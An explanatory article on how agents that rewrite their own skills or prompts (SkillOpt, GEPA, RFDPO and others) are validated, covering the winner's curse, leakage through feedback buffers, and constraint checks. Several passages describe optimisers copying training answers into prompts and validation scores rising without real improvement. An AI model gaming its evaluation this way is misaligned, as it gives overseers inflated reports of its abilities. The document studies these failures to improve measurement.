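# Training, validation and holdout data, and constraint checks, when an AI agent optimises its own skills or prompts

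## Why the data are split three ways

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in several steps, using tools such as a file editor or a command line, controlled by a program called a harness. Developers can improve an agent by training the model further, which changes its weights, the numbers inside the network. They can also leave the weights alone and rewrite the agent's prompt, its harness, or a skill, which is a reusable document or small folder of instructions and scripts that the agent loads before a task. The prompt, harness or skill that a developer is optimising is called an artifact.

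Language models increasingly do the rewriting too. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, list prompt optimisers, agents that revise their own memories and tools, and systems that search over whole programs. In each case, they point out, the program tries out a revision on a limited number of tasks and adopts it when the result beats the current version's.

### The loop and its three sets of tasks

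For example, an agent might be optimising a skill for editing spreadsheets. Each task consists of a workbook and a request, such as adding a column of quarterly totals. A grader, in this case a program that compares cells with the correct answer, marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. One complete attempt at one task is called a rollout.

1. The agent attempts a batch of tasks with the skill now in use, the incumbent.
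2. The optimiser, usually another call to a language model, reads the failed attempts and writes a new version of the skill, the candidate.
3. The agent attempts some tasks with the candidate, and the grader scores them.
4. An acceptance rule, also called a gate, either puts the candidate in the incumbent's place or discards it, and the loop starts again.

Piao, Wang and Chen write the same thing in symbols in *Do Self-Evolving Skills Generalize to Held-Out Tasks?* (2026). If s is the skill at round t, F the feedback from the failed runs and E the editor, the candidate is s′ = E(s, F). The skill at round t+1 is s′ if s′ passes the check and s otherwise.

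Suppose a team splits 200 spreadsheet tasks into a training set of 40, a validation set of 40 and a holdout set of 120. The sets differ in what they may influence. The optimiser may read everything about the training tasks, including the attempts, error messages and scores. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, gives the rule as "Anything goes on the training set". The validation tasks, which some papers call the selection or development set, may influence which candidate skills or prompts survive, but not what the optimiser writes in them. The holdout tasks, which many papers call the test set, may influence neither. The team runs them only after it has made all its choices, and reports the score on them. Leakage is any route by which information about validation or holdout tasks reaches a stage that should not have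 it.

The data are split into three sets, though using fewer would take less work, because two separate errors affect the scores. Each error makes the scores on a different set unreliable.

### Fitting the skill to the training tasks

The optimiser writes each edit to repair particular failures, and some edits work only on the tasks that prompted them. If several training workbooks keep their totals in column F, a line in the skill that sends the agent to column F will raise the training score but mislead the agent on workbooks that keep their totals elsewhere. This is called overfitting, which means that improvement on the tasks used for optimisation does not fully carry over to new tasks of the same kind.

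Piao and colleagues observed this in a single run of SkillOpt, an optimiser for skills, on tasks that require the agent to write programs for biomedical data. In the second round, the optimiser added general checks on files and on row and column counts. Training success rose by 2.5 percentage points and success on unseen tasks by 10. In the ninth round, it changed a rule about creating a summary file when the task requires one so that the agent always had to create one. Training success rose by 5 points, but success on unseen tasks fell by 5. The harmful edit had the larger training gain. Two edits from one run can't show how often this happens, but they do show that training scores cannot distinguish good edits from bad ones, because the optimiser wrote both edits to pass the training tasks.

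Validation tasks expose this error because the optimiser has never seen them. A skill that looks for totals in column F does not improve results on workbooks that keep them elsewhere.

### Picking the luckiest candidate

Validation introduces an error of its own, and it appears even when no candidate has overfitted anything. Suppose that the optimiser has written 20 versions of the spreadsheet skill and that all 20 are equally good: with any of them, the agent would solve 60% of all the spreadsheet tasks it might ever meet. The team scores each version on 40 tasks, drawn separately for each version. A score of this kind has a standard deviation of

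√(0.6 × 0.4 / 40) ≈ 0.077,

or 7.7 percentage points. Most versions will therefore score somewhere between 52% and 68%, purely by the luck of the draw. The highest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution lies on average about 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the best version will score about 60 + 1.87 × 7.7, or 74%. A team that reports 74% has overstated its skill by 14 points, and nobody has cheated. A new draw of tasks would bring the winner back to about 60%.

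Statisticians call this selection bias, or the winner's curse. The overstatement grows slowly with the number of candidates. Hu and Tang give the multiplier as 1.03 for 4 candidates and 1.77 for 16. It also shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so using 160 validation tasks instead of 40 would halve it to about 7 points.

Selection is still useful because real candidates differ in quality, so the winner is partly better and partly lucky. In Hu and Tang's model, the share of the winner's lead over the average candidate that is real equals s² / (s² + e²), where s is the spread of the candidates' true success rates and e is the noise in their scores. If the 20 spreadsheet skills have true success rates with a spread of 5 points around 60%, and the noise stays at 7.7 points, the top-scoring skill will score about 77% on average, but its true rate will be about 65%. The team would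 then believe the skill is 17 points better than the average candidate when it is about 5 points better.

Writing only one candidate per round does not remove the bias either. A candidate that is truly worse than the incumbent by one standard deviation of the noise in the comparison will still score higher about one time in six. The loop will then keep it and log an improvement, although the skill got worse. Hu and Tang calculate that the measured gain in these false acceptances is too high by 1.53 standard deviations on average.

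The problem predates language-model agents. Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, studied it in conventional classifiers, whose developers tune a few settings by minimising an estimated error. In one experiment they tuned a classifier on each of 1,000 artificial datasets of 64 examples. The estimated error fell at every step, but the true error fell only for the first 30 to 40 steps and then rose as the tuning began to fit chance patterns in the sample.

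Cawley and Talbot also compared a classifier that has one scaling setting with a more flexible version that has a separate setting for every input. On the *heart* benchmark dataset, which has 13 inputs, the flexible version did better on the criterion used for tuning (37.0 against 42.6, where lower is better) but made more errors on test data (22.8% against 16.7%). They suggest that having more settings makes it easier to fit the accidents of a small sample. A skill is free text, which can vary far more than 13 numbers, so their warning should apply at least as strongly to skills. They advise against using a validation error as an estimate of performance once someone has directly minimised it.

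Hu and Tang measured how much a holdout set matters in loops where small Qwen models rewrote their own instructions for sorting questions, classifying bank customers' queries and solving school mathematics problems. They kept 600 tasks out of each loop. When the loop chose among candidates with 16 validation tasks, the final validation score exceeded accuracy on the 600 by 13 to 20 points; with 256 validation tasks, the excess was 1 to 5 points. The loops reused one validation set for many rounds, so these figures include more than the bias from a single choice among candidates. Scoring the starting instruction and the loop's current best instruction from a late round on just 64 tasks never used for selection removed the average bias of the reported gain and cut the typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7. That error is still about as large as many of the gains people want to measure, so the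 estimate from a small holdout set is unbiased on average but imprecise.

### Why shared tasks reduce the inflation

The worked example gave each candidate its own draw of 40 tasks. Real loops nearly always score every candidate on the same validation tasks. This makes the inflation smaller, because the candidates share the part of their luck that comes from which tasks are in the set. If the 40 workbooks are unusually easy, all 20 skills score higher, but this doesn't change which one comes first, since only luck that differs between candidates can do that.

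Noise inflates the best score less when the candidates behave similarly. If any two skills' results on the same task have a correlation of 0.5, the candidate-specific part of the noise falls from 7.7 points to 5.5, and the best of 20 equally good skills scores about 70% instead of 74%. With a correlation of 0.9, it scores about 65%. Edited versions of one document usually pass and fail many of the same tasks. In Hu and Tang's runs, the candidate-specific part made up 44 to 60% of the noise variance in the measured gain over the incumbent.

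The gap between predicted and measured inflation was larger in a study of conventional machine learning. In *Winning by Peeking*, Zhang and Zhao (2026) re-examined their own program for choosing models automatically, which had been picking the best of several dozen candidates by their scores on the test data. A formula that treats the candidates' errors as independent predicted that this would inflate accuracy by 1.30 points, but the measured inflation was 0.27 points. Zhang and Zhao attribute the difference to the candidates being scored on the same test rows. That probably explains most of it, but their formula also overestimates the expected maximum, and for 40 candidates the exact value would lower the prediction to about 1.0. Even an inflation of 0.27 points mattered when competing programs performed similarly. On 104 datasets, choosing the model on validation data instead of test data,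 with everything else unchanged, reduced the share of datasets on which their program beat its two competitors from 37.5% to 32.7%.

*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) offers the same mechanism as an explanation for why years of competition on the same public benchmark test sets have produced less overfitting than theory suggests.

There are two reasons not to rely on this too heavily with agents. First, the shift common to all candidates cancels when they are compared, but it remains in the score that the team reports, and a team with one easy set of 40 tasks cannot tell that the set is easy. Second, agents can behave differently each time they attempt the same task. Hu and Tang, whose experiments did not involve agents, expect this kind of randomness to enlarge the winner's curse to the extent that it differs between candidates.

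### A bound for candidates fixed in advance

The 74% in the worked example is an average under particular assumptions. Learning theory also supplies a guarantee that needs no assumption about how good the candidates are or how much they resemble one another. For a single skill scored on m independent tasks, Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that the measured success rate misses the true one by ε or more to at most 2·exp(−2mε²). With K skills, the probability that at least one of the measurements misses by that much is at most K times as large. Setting 2K·exp(−2mε²) equal to a tolerated failure probability δ and solving for ε gives

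ε = √( ln(2K/δ) / (2m) ).

For K = 20 candidates, m = 40 tasks and δ = 0.05, the logarithm is 6.68 and ε is 0.29. So, with 95% confidence, all 20 validation scores are within 29 percentage points of the candidates' true success rates. A winner that scores 74% might have a true rate as low as 45%.

That guarantee is weak mainly because the validation set is small. The number of candidates, K, matters less because it sits inside a logarithm, so ten times as many candidates would widen the margin only from 29 points to about 34. Narrowing the margin to 5 points with 20 candidates would take more than 1,300 validation tasks, and few teams that optimise skills have nearly that many.

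The guarantee also requires all K candidates to exist before anyone looks at a validation score, and an optimisation loop violates this condition. The fifth-round candidate, for example, is an edit of the skill kept after the first four rounds, which was chosen using validation scores. Because later candidates depend on earlier scores, the formula no longer holds, and repeated use of one validation set requires different methods.

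### The same theory applied to skills

Shen, Li and Zhang (2026) use this branch of learning theory in *SkillOpt-Lite* to decide which parts of a skill optimiser are necessary. Their system is a simplified variant of SkillOpt. A coding agent reads the logs of past attempts as ordinary files, looks for failures shared by several tasks and writes a small patch to the skill. The system keeps the patch only if it raises the score on a separate validation set.

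Their argument compares two bounds on the error rate that a skill will have on new tasks. If the only evidence is the error on N training tasks, the true error is at most

training error + O( β + √(ln(1/δ)/N) ),

where the O hides constant factors. The term β measures stability: how much the agent's score on a new task would change, on average, if the optimiser had worked from the same training set with one task removed. An optimiser that copies the column names of one workbook into the skill has a large β, since removing that workbook would change the skill and its results. An optimiser that writes down only what many failures share has a small β. From this Shen and colleagues derive their instruction to the coding agent to look for patterns across tasks. Nobody knows the value of β for a language model that edits text, however, so the bound gives a direction and no number.

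With m validation tasks that played no part in writing the skill, the bound becomes

validation error + O( √(ln(1/δ)/m) ),

and β has disappeared. How the optimiser arrived at the skill no longer matters, because the evidence comes from tasks it could not have fitted. This only works if the validation set is strictly disjoint from the training set. Shen and colleagues object on this ground to several earlier systems, among them SkillCat and Trace2Skill, which in their account test a repair on the very training failures that prompted it, or on a subset of the training tasks.

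The formula as printed has no term for the number of candidates, although the validation set is used to choose among them. Shen and colleagues take the bound from Tong Zhang's textbook *Mathematical Analysis of Machine Learning Algorithms*, and the slides for the relevant chapter, *Model Selection*, do include such a term. For K candidates weighted equally and scores between 0 and 1, it is √(ln K / (2m)), which adds 19 points for 20 candidates and 40 tasks. The O could absorb that term if K never changed, but a loop that runs for longer tries more candidates. The textbook theorem also assumes that candidates do not depend on the validation tasks, whereas SkillOpt-Lite's later candidates do, through the gate's earlier decisions. The qualitative advice to keep the validation tasks separate and have enough of them is still sound.

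Shen and colleagues also followed the second half of that advice. Two of their six benchmarks had only 10 to 20 validation tasks. At a true success rate of 60%, the standard deviation of a score is 15 points with 10 tasks and 11 points with 20. On those two benchmarks, they changed the ratio of training, validation and holdout tasks from 2:1:7 to 2:2:6, which made the gate less erratic but the final measurement somewhat less precise.

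In a pilot study by Shen and colleagues, a coding assistant read one batch of attempts by a small model, GPT-5.4-nano, and edited the skills directly. Nobody checked the edits before the final test. On two of four benchmarks, one of mathematics and one of questions about documents, the edited skills beat SkillOpt after four full passes through its training data. On the spreadsheet benchmark, the edited skill did worse than the skill it started from. Shen and colleagues take this as proof that validation is necessary. One bad edit on one benchmark is weak evidence for such a general claim, but it fits the expectation that an unchecked edit may be excellent or harmful, and that without validation tasks the team learns which only after it has finished.

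### Scores and constraint checks

Even when a candidate's higher score is real, the candidate can be unacceptable. For example, a new version of the spreadsheet skill might solve 70% of tasks instead of 60%, but have the agent overwrite the user's original workbook without keeping a copy. Another version might be so long that it leaves too little room for the user's own data in the model's context, the limited amount of text the model can take in at once. A grader that checks only the cells of the finished workbook will not detect the lost original, and it may never detect the lack of room if the validation workbooks are small.

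A constraint check deals with such cases. It is a pass-or-fail requirement separate from the score, such as a size limit, a passing test suite or an unchanged purpose. The team rejects any candidate that fails it, whatever its score. If the team instead subtracted a few points for overwriting the original, a skill that gained enough points elsewhere would still be accepted.

HarnessOpt, the extension of SkillOpt-Lite that rewrites the harness instead of the skill, uses both constraint checks and scored tasks. The optimiser may change only files on an approved list; the skills and certain settings are read-only. A candidate harness must then pass a check that the code compiles and a trial on five tasks. If it passes both, it runs on the full validation set, where it must either beat the best score so far by more than a margin meant to filter out noise or show clear progress on a finer-grained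 secondary measure. The list of approved files and the compile check give the same answer every time, so a candidate cannot pass them by luck, and they need almost no compute. But they don't measure whether the new harness is better, so the team still needs tasks that the optimiser has not seen.

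## How GEPA chooses prompts by their validation scores

GEPA (Genetic-Pareto) is an optimiser that rewrites the prompts of a language-model system. The system may contain several prompts, such as one for writing search queries and one for summarising the results, and GEPA rewrites one at a time. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, present it as an alternative to reinforcement learning that needs fewer trial runs. Reinforcement learning improves a model by changing its weights.

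### One round of the search

GEPA needs training tasks for feedback and a separate validation set for scores only. It adds the starting prompt to a pool of candidates and scores it on every validation task. Each round then has five steps.

1. GEPA draws a parent prompt from the pool, using the validation scores.
2. It runs the parent on a small batch of training tasks (three in all of the paper's experiments). It records the attempts, the scores and any written feedback from the grader, such as a compiler's error message or a list of documents that the system failed to find.
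3. A language model, the reflection model, reads this record and writes a new version of the prompt.
4. GEPA runs the new prompt on the same three tasks and discards it unless the score has risen.
5. A prompt that passes joins the pool, and GEPA scores it on the whole validation set.

When the budget of rollouts runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the highest average validation score.

The small-batch test in step 4 saves a lot of compute. With 300 validation tasks, a proposal that fails the test uses 6 rollouts and one that passes uses 306. But the test is weak evidence of quality, because the reflection model has just read failures on the same three tasks. Shen and colleagues criticise SkillCat and Trace2Skill for this weakness. It does less harm in GEPA, where passing only admits a prompt to the pool. However, no step requires a new prompt to beat its parent on validation, so the pool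 can contain prompts that are worse than their parents.

### How GEPA draws a parent

GEPA picks the next prompt to modify from those that do best on at least one validation task. Agrawal and colleagues found that always picking the prompt with the best average so far tends to trap the search, which finds one good approach and then uses the rest of the budget on failed attempts to refine it.

Suppose the pool holds three prompts for a spreadsheet agent, and the validation set has four workbooks. A pass scores 1 and a fail scores 0.

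| Prompt | Workbook 1 | Workbook 2 | Workbook 3 | Workbook 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

For each workbook, GEPA lists the prompts with the highest score. A and C tie for the lead on workbooks 1 and 2, A leads alone on workbook 3, and B leads alone on workbook 4. GEPA then removes every dominated prompt. A prompt is dominated if another prompt scores at least as high on every workbook and higher on at least one. A dominates C, so GEPA removes C, leaving A and B as the Pareto frontier. GEPA picks the parent at random from these two, weighting each by the number of workbooks on which it leads, so it picks A with probability 3/4 and B with probability 1/4.

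A rule that kept the two prompts with the best averages would have kept A and C. GEPA drops C, although its average is twice B's, because C solves nothing that A doesn't. B might, for example, contain an instruction about merged cells that A lacks, and a descendant of B could keep that instruction and fix the rest. If the budget ran out now, GEPA would still return A, because it chooses the final prompt by average score.

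Agrawal and colleagues compared rules for choosing the parent prompt on four benchmarks with Qwen3 8B, a small open model. The starting prompts averaged 48.8% on holdout tasks. Always choosing the prompt with the best average validation score as the parent raised this to 54.9%, and GEPA's rule raised it to 61.3%.

B may have passed workbook 4 by luck. If so, using it as a parent wastes some rollouts, but GEPA will still return a descendant of B only if its average score is high.

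### What the optimiser sees of the validation set

The reflection model never sees the validation questions, their correct answers, attempts at them or feedback on those attempts, so it can't copy validation answers into a prompt. GEPA uses validation scores only to choose which prompts become parents and which prompt to return. It uses the scores for individual tasks, which reveal more about the validation set than an average would. Over many rounds, the search favours wording that happens to suit those tasks, which biases the winning prompt's validation score upwards.

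The reflection model can copy training answers into the prompt, and GEPA's standard instructions nearly tell it to. They direct the model to "identify all niche and domain specific factual information about the task" and include that information in the prompt, because the assistant may not have it later.

The separation also depends on the user supplying a validation set. Many developers run GEPA through DSPy, an open-source framework for building language-model programs. If they supply only a training set, DSPy uses it for validation too and logs a warning that this "makes GEPA overfit prompts to the provided trainset". DSPy's *GEPA in depth*, a guide for users, mentions this default without the warning. GEPA then chooses the winning prompt by its score on the same tasks the reflection model has read, so the final score is almost no guide to performance on new tasks.

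The mode is appropriate when the user wants the best solution to each listed problem and has no further tasks in mind. Agrawal and colleagues used it this way to write fast code for graphics processors.

DSPy also advises users to provide the smallest validation set that still matches the tasks they care about, and to keep the training set as large as possible. If the validation set has more than 35 tasks, the software suggests considering a smaller sample. A smaller set leaves more of the budget for new prompts, since every prompt that enters the pool requires a full pass through the validation set, but it also makes the final choice noisier.

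### The developers' own results

Agrawal and colleagues used six benchmarks and a conventional three-way split. The last two columns give holdout scores in percent for the starting prompts and for GEPA's prompts.

| Benchmark | Training / validation / holdout tasks | GPT-4.1 Mini | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several documents) | 150 / 300 / 300 | 38.0 → 69.0 | 42.3 → 62.3 |
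| HoVer (checking claims against documents) | 150 / 300 / 300 | 46.3 → 51.7 | 35.3 → 52.3 |
| IFBench (following exact instructions) | 150 / 300 / 294 | 47.8 → 52.7 | 36.9 → 38.6 |
| PUPA (hiding private details from an outside model) | 111 / 111 / 221 | 78.6 → 94.5 | 80.8 → 91.9 |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 45 / 45 / 30 | 49.3 → 59.3 | 27.3 → 32.0 |
| LiveBench-Math | about 123 each | 58.2 → 64.1 | 48.7 → 52.0 |

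The average gain was 12.2 points with GPT-4.1 Mini and 9.6 with Qwen3 8B. With Qwen3 8B, reinforcement learning gained about 6 points less. The developers took these measurements themselves, but on holdout tasks. The AIME figures are the least certain because they come from only 30 questions. The system attempted each question five times, which averages out the model's randomness but does not add any questions.

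On IFBench, validation did not reveal that a prompt had become worse at handling new kinds of constraint. The benchmark's holdout tasks use 58 kinds of constraint that do not occur in the training or validation tasks. With Qwen3 8B, a variant of GEPA that also merges prompts from separate lines of descent returned a prompt that scored 28.2% on the holdout set, compared with 36.9% for the starting prompt. The starting prompt never leaves the pool, so the returned prompt must have done at least as well on the 300 validation tasks. Agrawal and colleagues attribute this variant's poor results with Qwen3 8B to the timing and number of merges.

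### A deep-research agent and topics it had not seen

Two studies from October 2026 compare validation gains with holdout gains more directly. In *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026) ran the open-source version of GEPA on an agent that searches a fixed collection of news articles and writes a report with citations. The agent used GPT-5.4, and the reflection model was GPT-5.5. A wrong answer scored zero. Otherwise, the score ranged from 0 to 1 and depended on four properties of the citations: whether the link existed, the source was relevant, the source supported the claim, and the numbering was right. Language models judged relevance and support.

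The questions come in groups that share a source article. A random split could put questions about the same article in both the training and holdout sets. A fact copied into the prompt from a training question might then help answer a holdout question, and the higher holdout score would look like a general improvement. Lumer and colleagues therefore assigned each topic to only one set. They used 24 training tasks on 12 topics, 24 validation tasks on 12 other topics, and 500 holdout tasks on 254 further topics.

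In the main run, the validation score rose from 0.672 to 0.874, a gain of 0.202. The holdout score rose from 0.702 to 0.781, a gain of 0.079 with a 95% confidence interval of 0.051 to 0.107. The validation gain was about 2.6 times the holdout gain, so reporting it alone would have overstated the improvement. Two further runs gained 0.130 and 0.112 on the holdout set, so the improvement is real, at least by these judges' scores. The validation gain exceeded the holdout gain by 0.123, 0.160 and 0.034 in the three runs, a difference that varied far more than the holdout gain itself.

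The main run also shows that a prompt can pass the small-batch test and still do worse on validation. The last two prompts to enter the pool were both edits of the eventual winner. Both scored higher than the winner on their three training tasks, but 0.069 and 0.034 lower on validation.

Training questions paired with their answers made up 52% of the words in one winning prompt and 39% in the other. Lumer and colleagues tested whether these copied answers explained the large validation gain. On the 24 training questions themselves, the new prompts scored only 0.090 above the old ones, about the same as the gain on unseen topics. The researchers conclude that the copied answers contributed nothing. But the agent already answered about 92% of those questions correctly with the old prompts, which left little room for copied answers to help. They could raise scores on tasks where the agent cannot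 look the answer up.

The key could not have caused the gap in any case. The validation topics do not appear in the training set either, so memorised training answers could not have raised the validation score.

Lumer and colleagues attribute the gap to picking a winner from a few tasks scored by a noisy judge. This could plausibly produce a gap of 0.123. Their holdout results imply that the change in score on a single task has a standard deviation of about 0.32, so the average gain over 24 tasks has a standard deviation of about 0.065, even before anyone picks a winner. The gap is just under two of these standard deviations. The evidence that the small number of tasks contributes is stronger than the evidence that the judge does. In a separate comparison with two runs per setting, judging every attempt three times and combining the verdicts did not shrink the gap, which was 0.049, against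 0.043 with single judging. Nobody has yet repeated the experiment with a larger validation set, which would directly test whether the number of tasks matters.

In one setting of the same comparison, the reflection model received one overall score instead of comments on each aspect of the citations. Validation scores still rose by 0.040 on average, but holdout scores fell by 0.021. Two runs are too few to estimate the size of that loss precisely, but they show that validation scores on 24 tasks can rise by a few points without any real improvement.

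A constraint check, such as a length limit or a search for text copied from the training tasks, could also catch an answer key that fills half of a prompt. GEPA's published algorithm has no such check and relies on scores alone. DSPy lets users replace the component that writes new prompts with one that enforces limits on length or format.

### When validation tasks also supply feedback

Mitra and Mahmud (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, studied a different optimiser, their own RFDPO (Reflective Feedback-Driven Prompt Optimization), in which GPT-5 rewrites prompts for two smaller models. It runs for at most three rounds and has no gate, so every changed prompt becomes the starting point for the next round, even if its validation score fell. Of 19 runs on five benchmarks, 17 returned an edited prompt. On average, those prompts gained 7.9 percentage points on validation tasks and 5.2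 points, about two thirds as much, on holdout tasks.

From the second round on, GPT-5 writes each prompt after seeing every validation task whose result changed after the last edit, together with the correct answer. The validation tasks therefore serve partly as training data, and the 2.7-point gap reflects both overfitting and selection bias. Eight of the 17 runs returned the prompt from the last round, whatever its validation score, and the other nine returned the prompt with the best validation score. The eight gained 7.8 points on validation tasks and 3.4 on holdout tasks, while the nine gained 8.0 and 6.7. Selection bias alone would produce a larger gap in the nine runs that chose the best score. But all eight last-round runs used the weaker GPT-4o-mini, and most of the others used GPT-4.1 Mini, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the selection rule from that of the model.

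The runs behind these averages also differed widely. In a run on legal questions about whether a statement counts as hearsay, GPT-4.1 Mini's score rose from 76% to 96% on 25 validation tasks but only from 71.4% to 73.5% on 49 holdout tasks. Mitra and Mahmud compared the results task by task and found that the new prompt solved seven holdout tasks that the original had failed, but failed six that the original had solved. On IFBench, the same model gained more on holdout tasks (23.8 points) than on validation tasks (14.3 points). Some of this variation is noise, because each run had only 30 to 66 holdout tasks and each setting was run only once.

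RFDPO's instructions forbid GPT-5 from reusing the scenario of any task it has seen, even with the names changed. Mitra and Mahmud then searched the returned prompts for eight-word sequences that also occur in the benchmark files, though this search would miss a paraphrased answer. They found none in 16 of the 19 prompts, and only a stock mathematical phrase or an answer template in the other three.

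On the hearsay task, an earlier version of RFDPO raised accuracy on 64 holdout tasks from 68.8% to 73.4% without the optimiser receiving those tasks. When the optimiser received the same 64 tasks as feedback, accuracy on them rose to 95.3%.

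## How SkillOpt accepts or rejects an edit to a skill

Researchers at Microsoft and three Chinese universities released SkillOpt in May 2026. It keeps a single skill and tests each set of edits before adopting it, whereas GEPA keeps a pool of prompts that can include weak ones. *SKILLOPT* (Yang, Gong et al., 2026) models the procedure on neural network training, with the skill in place of the weights and a few edits in place of a small adjustment to them.

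### One round of editing

SkillOpt uses two models. The target model attempts the tasks, and the optimiser edits the skill. With the default settings, a round has six steps.

1. The target model attempts 40 training tasks with the current skill, and the grader scores the attempts.
2. The program separates failures from successes and divides each into groups of eight. The optimiser reads each group and proposes edits. Its instructions ask for patterns that several attempts share and forbid it to write task-specific values into the skill.
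3. The optimiser merges the proposals and removes duplicates. Edits that repair failures take priority over edits that reinforce successes.
4. The optimiser ranks the remaining edits by expected usefulness, and the program applies only the top few. The cap starts at four edits and falls to two during the run. Each edit adds, replaces or deletes a passage.
5. The target model attempts every validation task with the resulting candidate.
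6. The candidate replaces the current skill only if its validation score is strictly higher. A tie counts as a rejection.

When the program rejects edits, it stores them in a buffer with the failures that prompted them and the drop in validation score. The optimiser reads the buffer in later rounds of the same epoch. An epoch is one pass through the training tasks, and a run has four epochs.

From the second epoch on, SkillOpt also makes a slower update. The target model attempts the same 20 training tasks once with the skill from the end of the previous epoch and once with the current skill. Based on which results improved, got worse or stayed the same, the optimiser writes general guidance into a protected section of the skill that ordinary edits cannot change. It also writes notes for its own later use, which are never added to the skill.

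In the published algorithm, the new guidance must pass the same validation gate as any other change. But according to Microsoft's *SkillOpt Documentation & Reproduction Guide*, the released software by default inserts the guidance into both the current skill and the best skill so far, whatever its effect on the validation score. Unless the user switches on the published rule, the final skill can contain text that has not been tested on the validation data.

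### The formulas and the size of the splits

Yang and colleagues write the choice of the final skill as

s* = argmax over s in C(D_tr) of (1/|D_sel|) · Σ r(s, x), summed over the tasks x in D_sel,

and the result they report as

Test(s*) = (1/|D_test|) · Σ r(s*, x), summed over the tasks x in D_test.

Here r(s, x) is the score, from 0 to 1, of an attempt at task x with skill s. D_tr, D_sel and D_test are the training, validation and holdout sets, and C(D_tr) is the set of candidates that the optimiser writes from the training tasks. The first formula selects the candidate with the highest average validation score, and the second gives the score of that one skill on the holdout set.

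If the gate checks every edit, SkillOpt tests candidates one at a time and accepts each only if it has a higher validation score than the current skill. The last accepted skill therefore has the highest validation score of all the skills tried. Because the skill was selected for that score, the score tends to overstate how well it performs (the winner's curse), which is why the paper reports holdout scores.

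The appendix gives a 2:1:7 ratio of training, validation and holdout tasks for benchmarks without their own split. LiveMathematicianBench (LiveMath), a set of multiple-choice mathematics questions, has 35 training tasks, which implies about 18 validation and 124 holdout tasks. The percentages reported for SpreadsheetBench fit a holdout set of 280 tasks, which implies 80 training and 40 validation tasks. ALFWorld, a simulation of household chores, has its own split of 39 training, 140 validation and 134 holdout tasks.

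With 18 validation tasks, solving one more raises the score by 5.6 points, which is enough for acceptance. Chance alone typically moves a score on so few tasks by about twice that amount. The strict rule therefore rejects edits that make no measured difference, but it gives little protection against edits that score higher by chance. The algorithm also stores the current skill's score and never measures it again. If chance inflated that score, later candidates must still beat it, and the algorithm will reject some real improvements.

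The rule also doesn't consider which tasks a candidate solves, so an edit that fixes five validation tasks and breaks four others passes. *SAGE* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) keeps SkillOpt's optimiser and replaces only the acceptance rule. Under the original rule, accepted edits broke between 2.5% and 42.8% of the tasks that the skill had already solved, depending on the benchmark and model. Some of those breaks are probably random, because an agent can solve a task once and then fail it with the same skill. *SAGE*'s rule compares the old and new skills task by task and accepts an edit only if it fixes more tasks than it breaks, by a margin that chance would not easily explain. An edit that fixes eight tasks and breaks none would pass at the usual level of significance, but one that fixes five and breaks three would not.

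### The cap on edits

The cap limits how far a candidate may move from the current skill. Yang and colleagues want it to stop a rewrite from erasing useful rules, adding instructions that conflict with existing ones, or fitting the whole skill to a few recent failures. It also keeps successive versions similar, so a record of what failed earlier still applies to the current text.

A candidate cannot exceed the cap on edits, because the program discards surplus edits before it builds the candidate. But the cap doesn't limit the length of each edit, so a single edit could replace a long section. The published algorithm sets no separate limit on the skill's length.

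Removing the cap on edits lowered holdout scores by 1.8 to 4.0 points on the three benchmarks Yang and colleagues tested. Caps of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 edits gave LiveMath scores of 62.1, 60.5, 56.5, 66.9 and 65.3, with no clear trend. A cap of 16 did at least as well as a cap of 4 on all three benchmarks. These results support having some cap, but they don't show that a low cap works better than a fairly high one.

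### What the buffer reveals about the validation tasks

The optimiser never sees the validation tasks, but it can read in the buffer how far each rejected candidate lowered the validation score. Suppose the validation set has 40 workbooks, and a rule about merged cells lowers the score by 10 points while a rule about date formats lowers it by 2.5. The optimiser can infer that the merged-cells rule conflicts with something common in those workbooks and take that into account in its next proposal.

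This is a form of leakage, because validation results influence what the optimiser writes. In any loop with a gate, the candidates depend on validation scores as well as the training tasks, and the buffer strengthens that dependence. The formula above leaves out the dependence on validation scores.

With 40 pass-or-fail tasks, a score has 41 possible values, so each reported score leaks at most 5.4 bits of information, compared with one bit for a bare acceptance or rejection. That is far too little to copy answers from, but over many rounds it can inflate the final validation score. GEPA's use of scores for individual tasks can have the same effect.

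The holdout score is not affected in this way, because no holdout task or score enters the loop and the skill is fixed before the team runs the holdout tasks. If the buffer has led the optimiser to overfit the validation set, the holdout score will simply be lower. For one final skill and 280 holdout tasks, Hoeffding's inequality gives a 95% margin of about 8 points, however the optimiser found the skill. This margin no longer holds if the team looks at the holdout score, changes a setting and runs the loop again.

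The buffer can also mislead the optimiser, because a rejected candidate may combine four edits of which three were good. *EVISKILL*, a related optimiser, therefore keeps edits that have some support even after it rejects the revision that contained them. *EVISKILL* (2026) reports that when the optimiser no longer carried forward these edits and unresolved evidence, average accuracy across three GPT models on the AppWorld benchmark fell from 89.7% to 85.5%.

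### Results and the skills themselves

Yang and colleagues compared SkillOpt with hand-written skills, skills a model wrote in one go, and four other optimisers, including GEPA. They tested seven target models on six benchmarks in direct chat, and one of those models on five benchmarks in each of the coding agents Codex and Claude Code. SkillOpt had the best or joint-best holdout score in all 52 settings. With GPT-5.5 in direct chat, the average score was 58.8% with no skill and 82.3% with SkillOpt. Choosing the best competing method separately for each benchmark gives an average of 76.9%.

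The table shows GPT-5.5's holdout scores in direct chat (in percent), the number of updates the gate accepted, and the length of the final skill in tokens (the word fragments a model reads).

| Benchmark | No skill | Hand-written skill | SkillOpt | Accepted updates | Final length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SearchQA (questions with search results) | 77.7 | 81.8 | 87.3 | 4 | 857 |
| SpreadsheetBench | 41.8 | 72.9 | 80.7 | 4 | 1,995 |
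| OfficeQA (questions about office documents) | 33.1 | 66.9 | 72.1 | 1 | 883 |
| DocVQA (questions about document images) | 78.8 | 90.1 | 91.2 | 3 | 959 |
| LiveMath | 37.6 | 38.4 | 66.9 | 1 | 379 |
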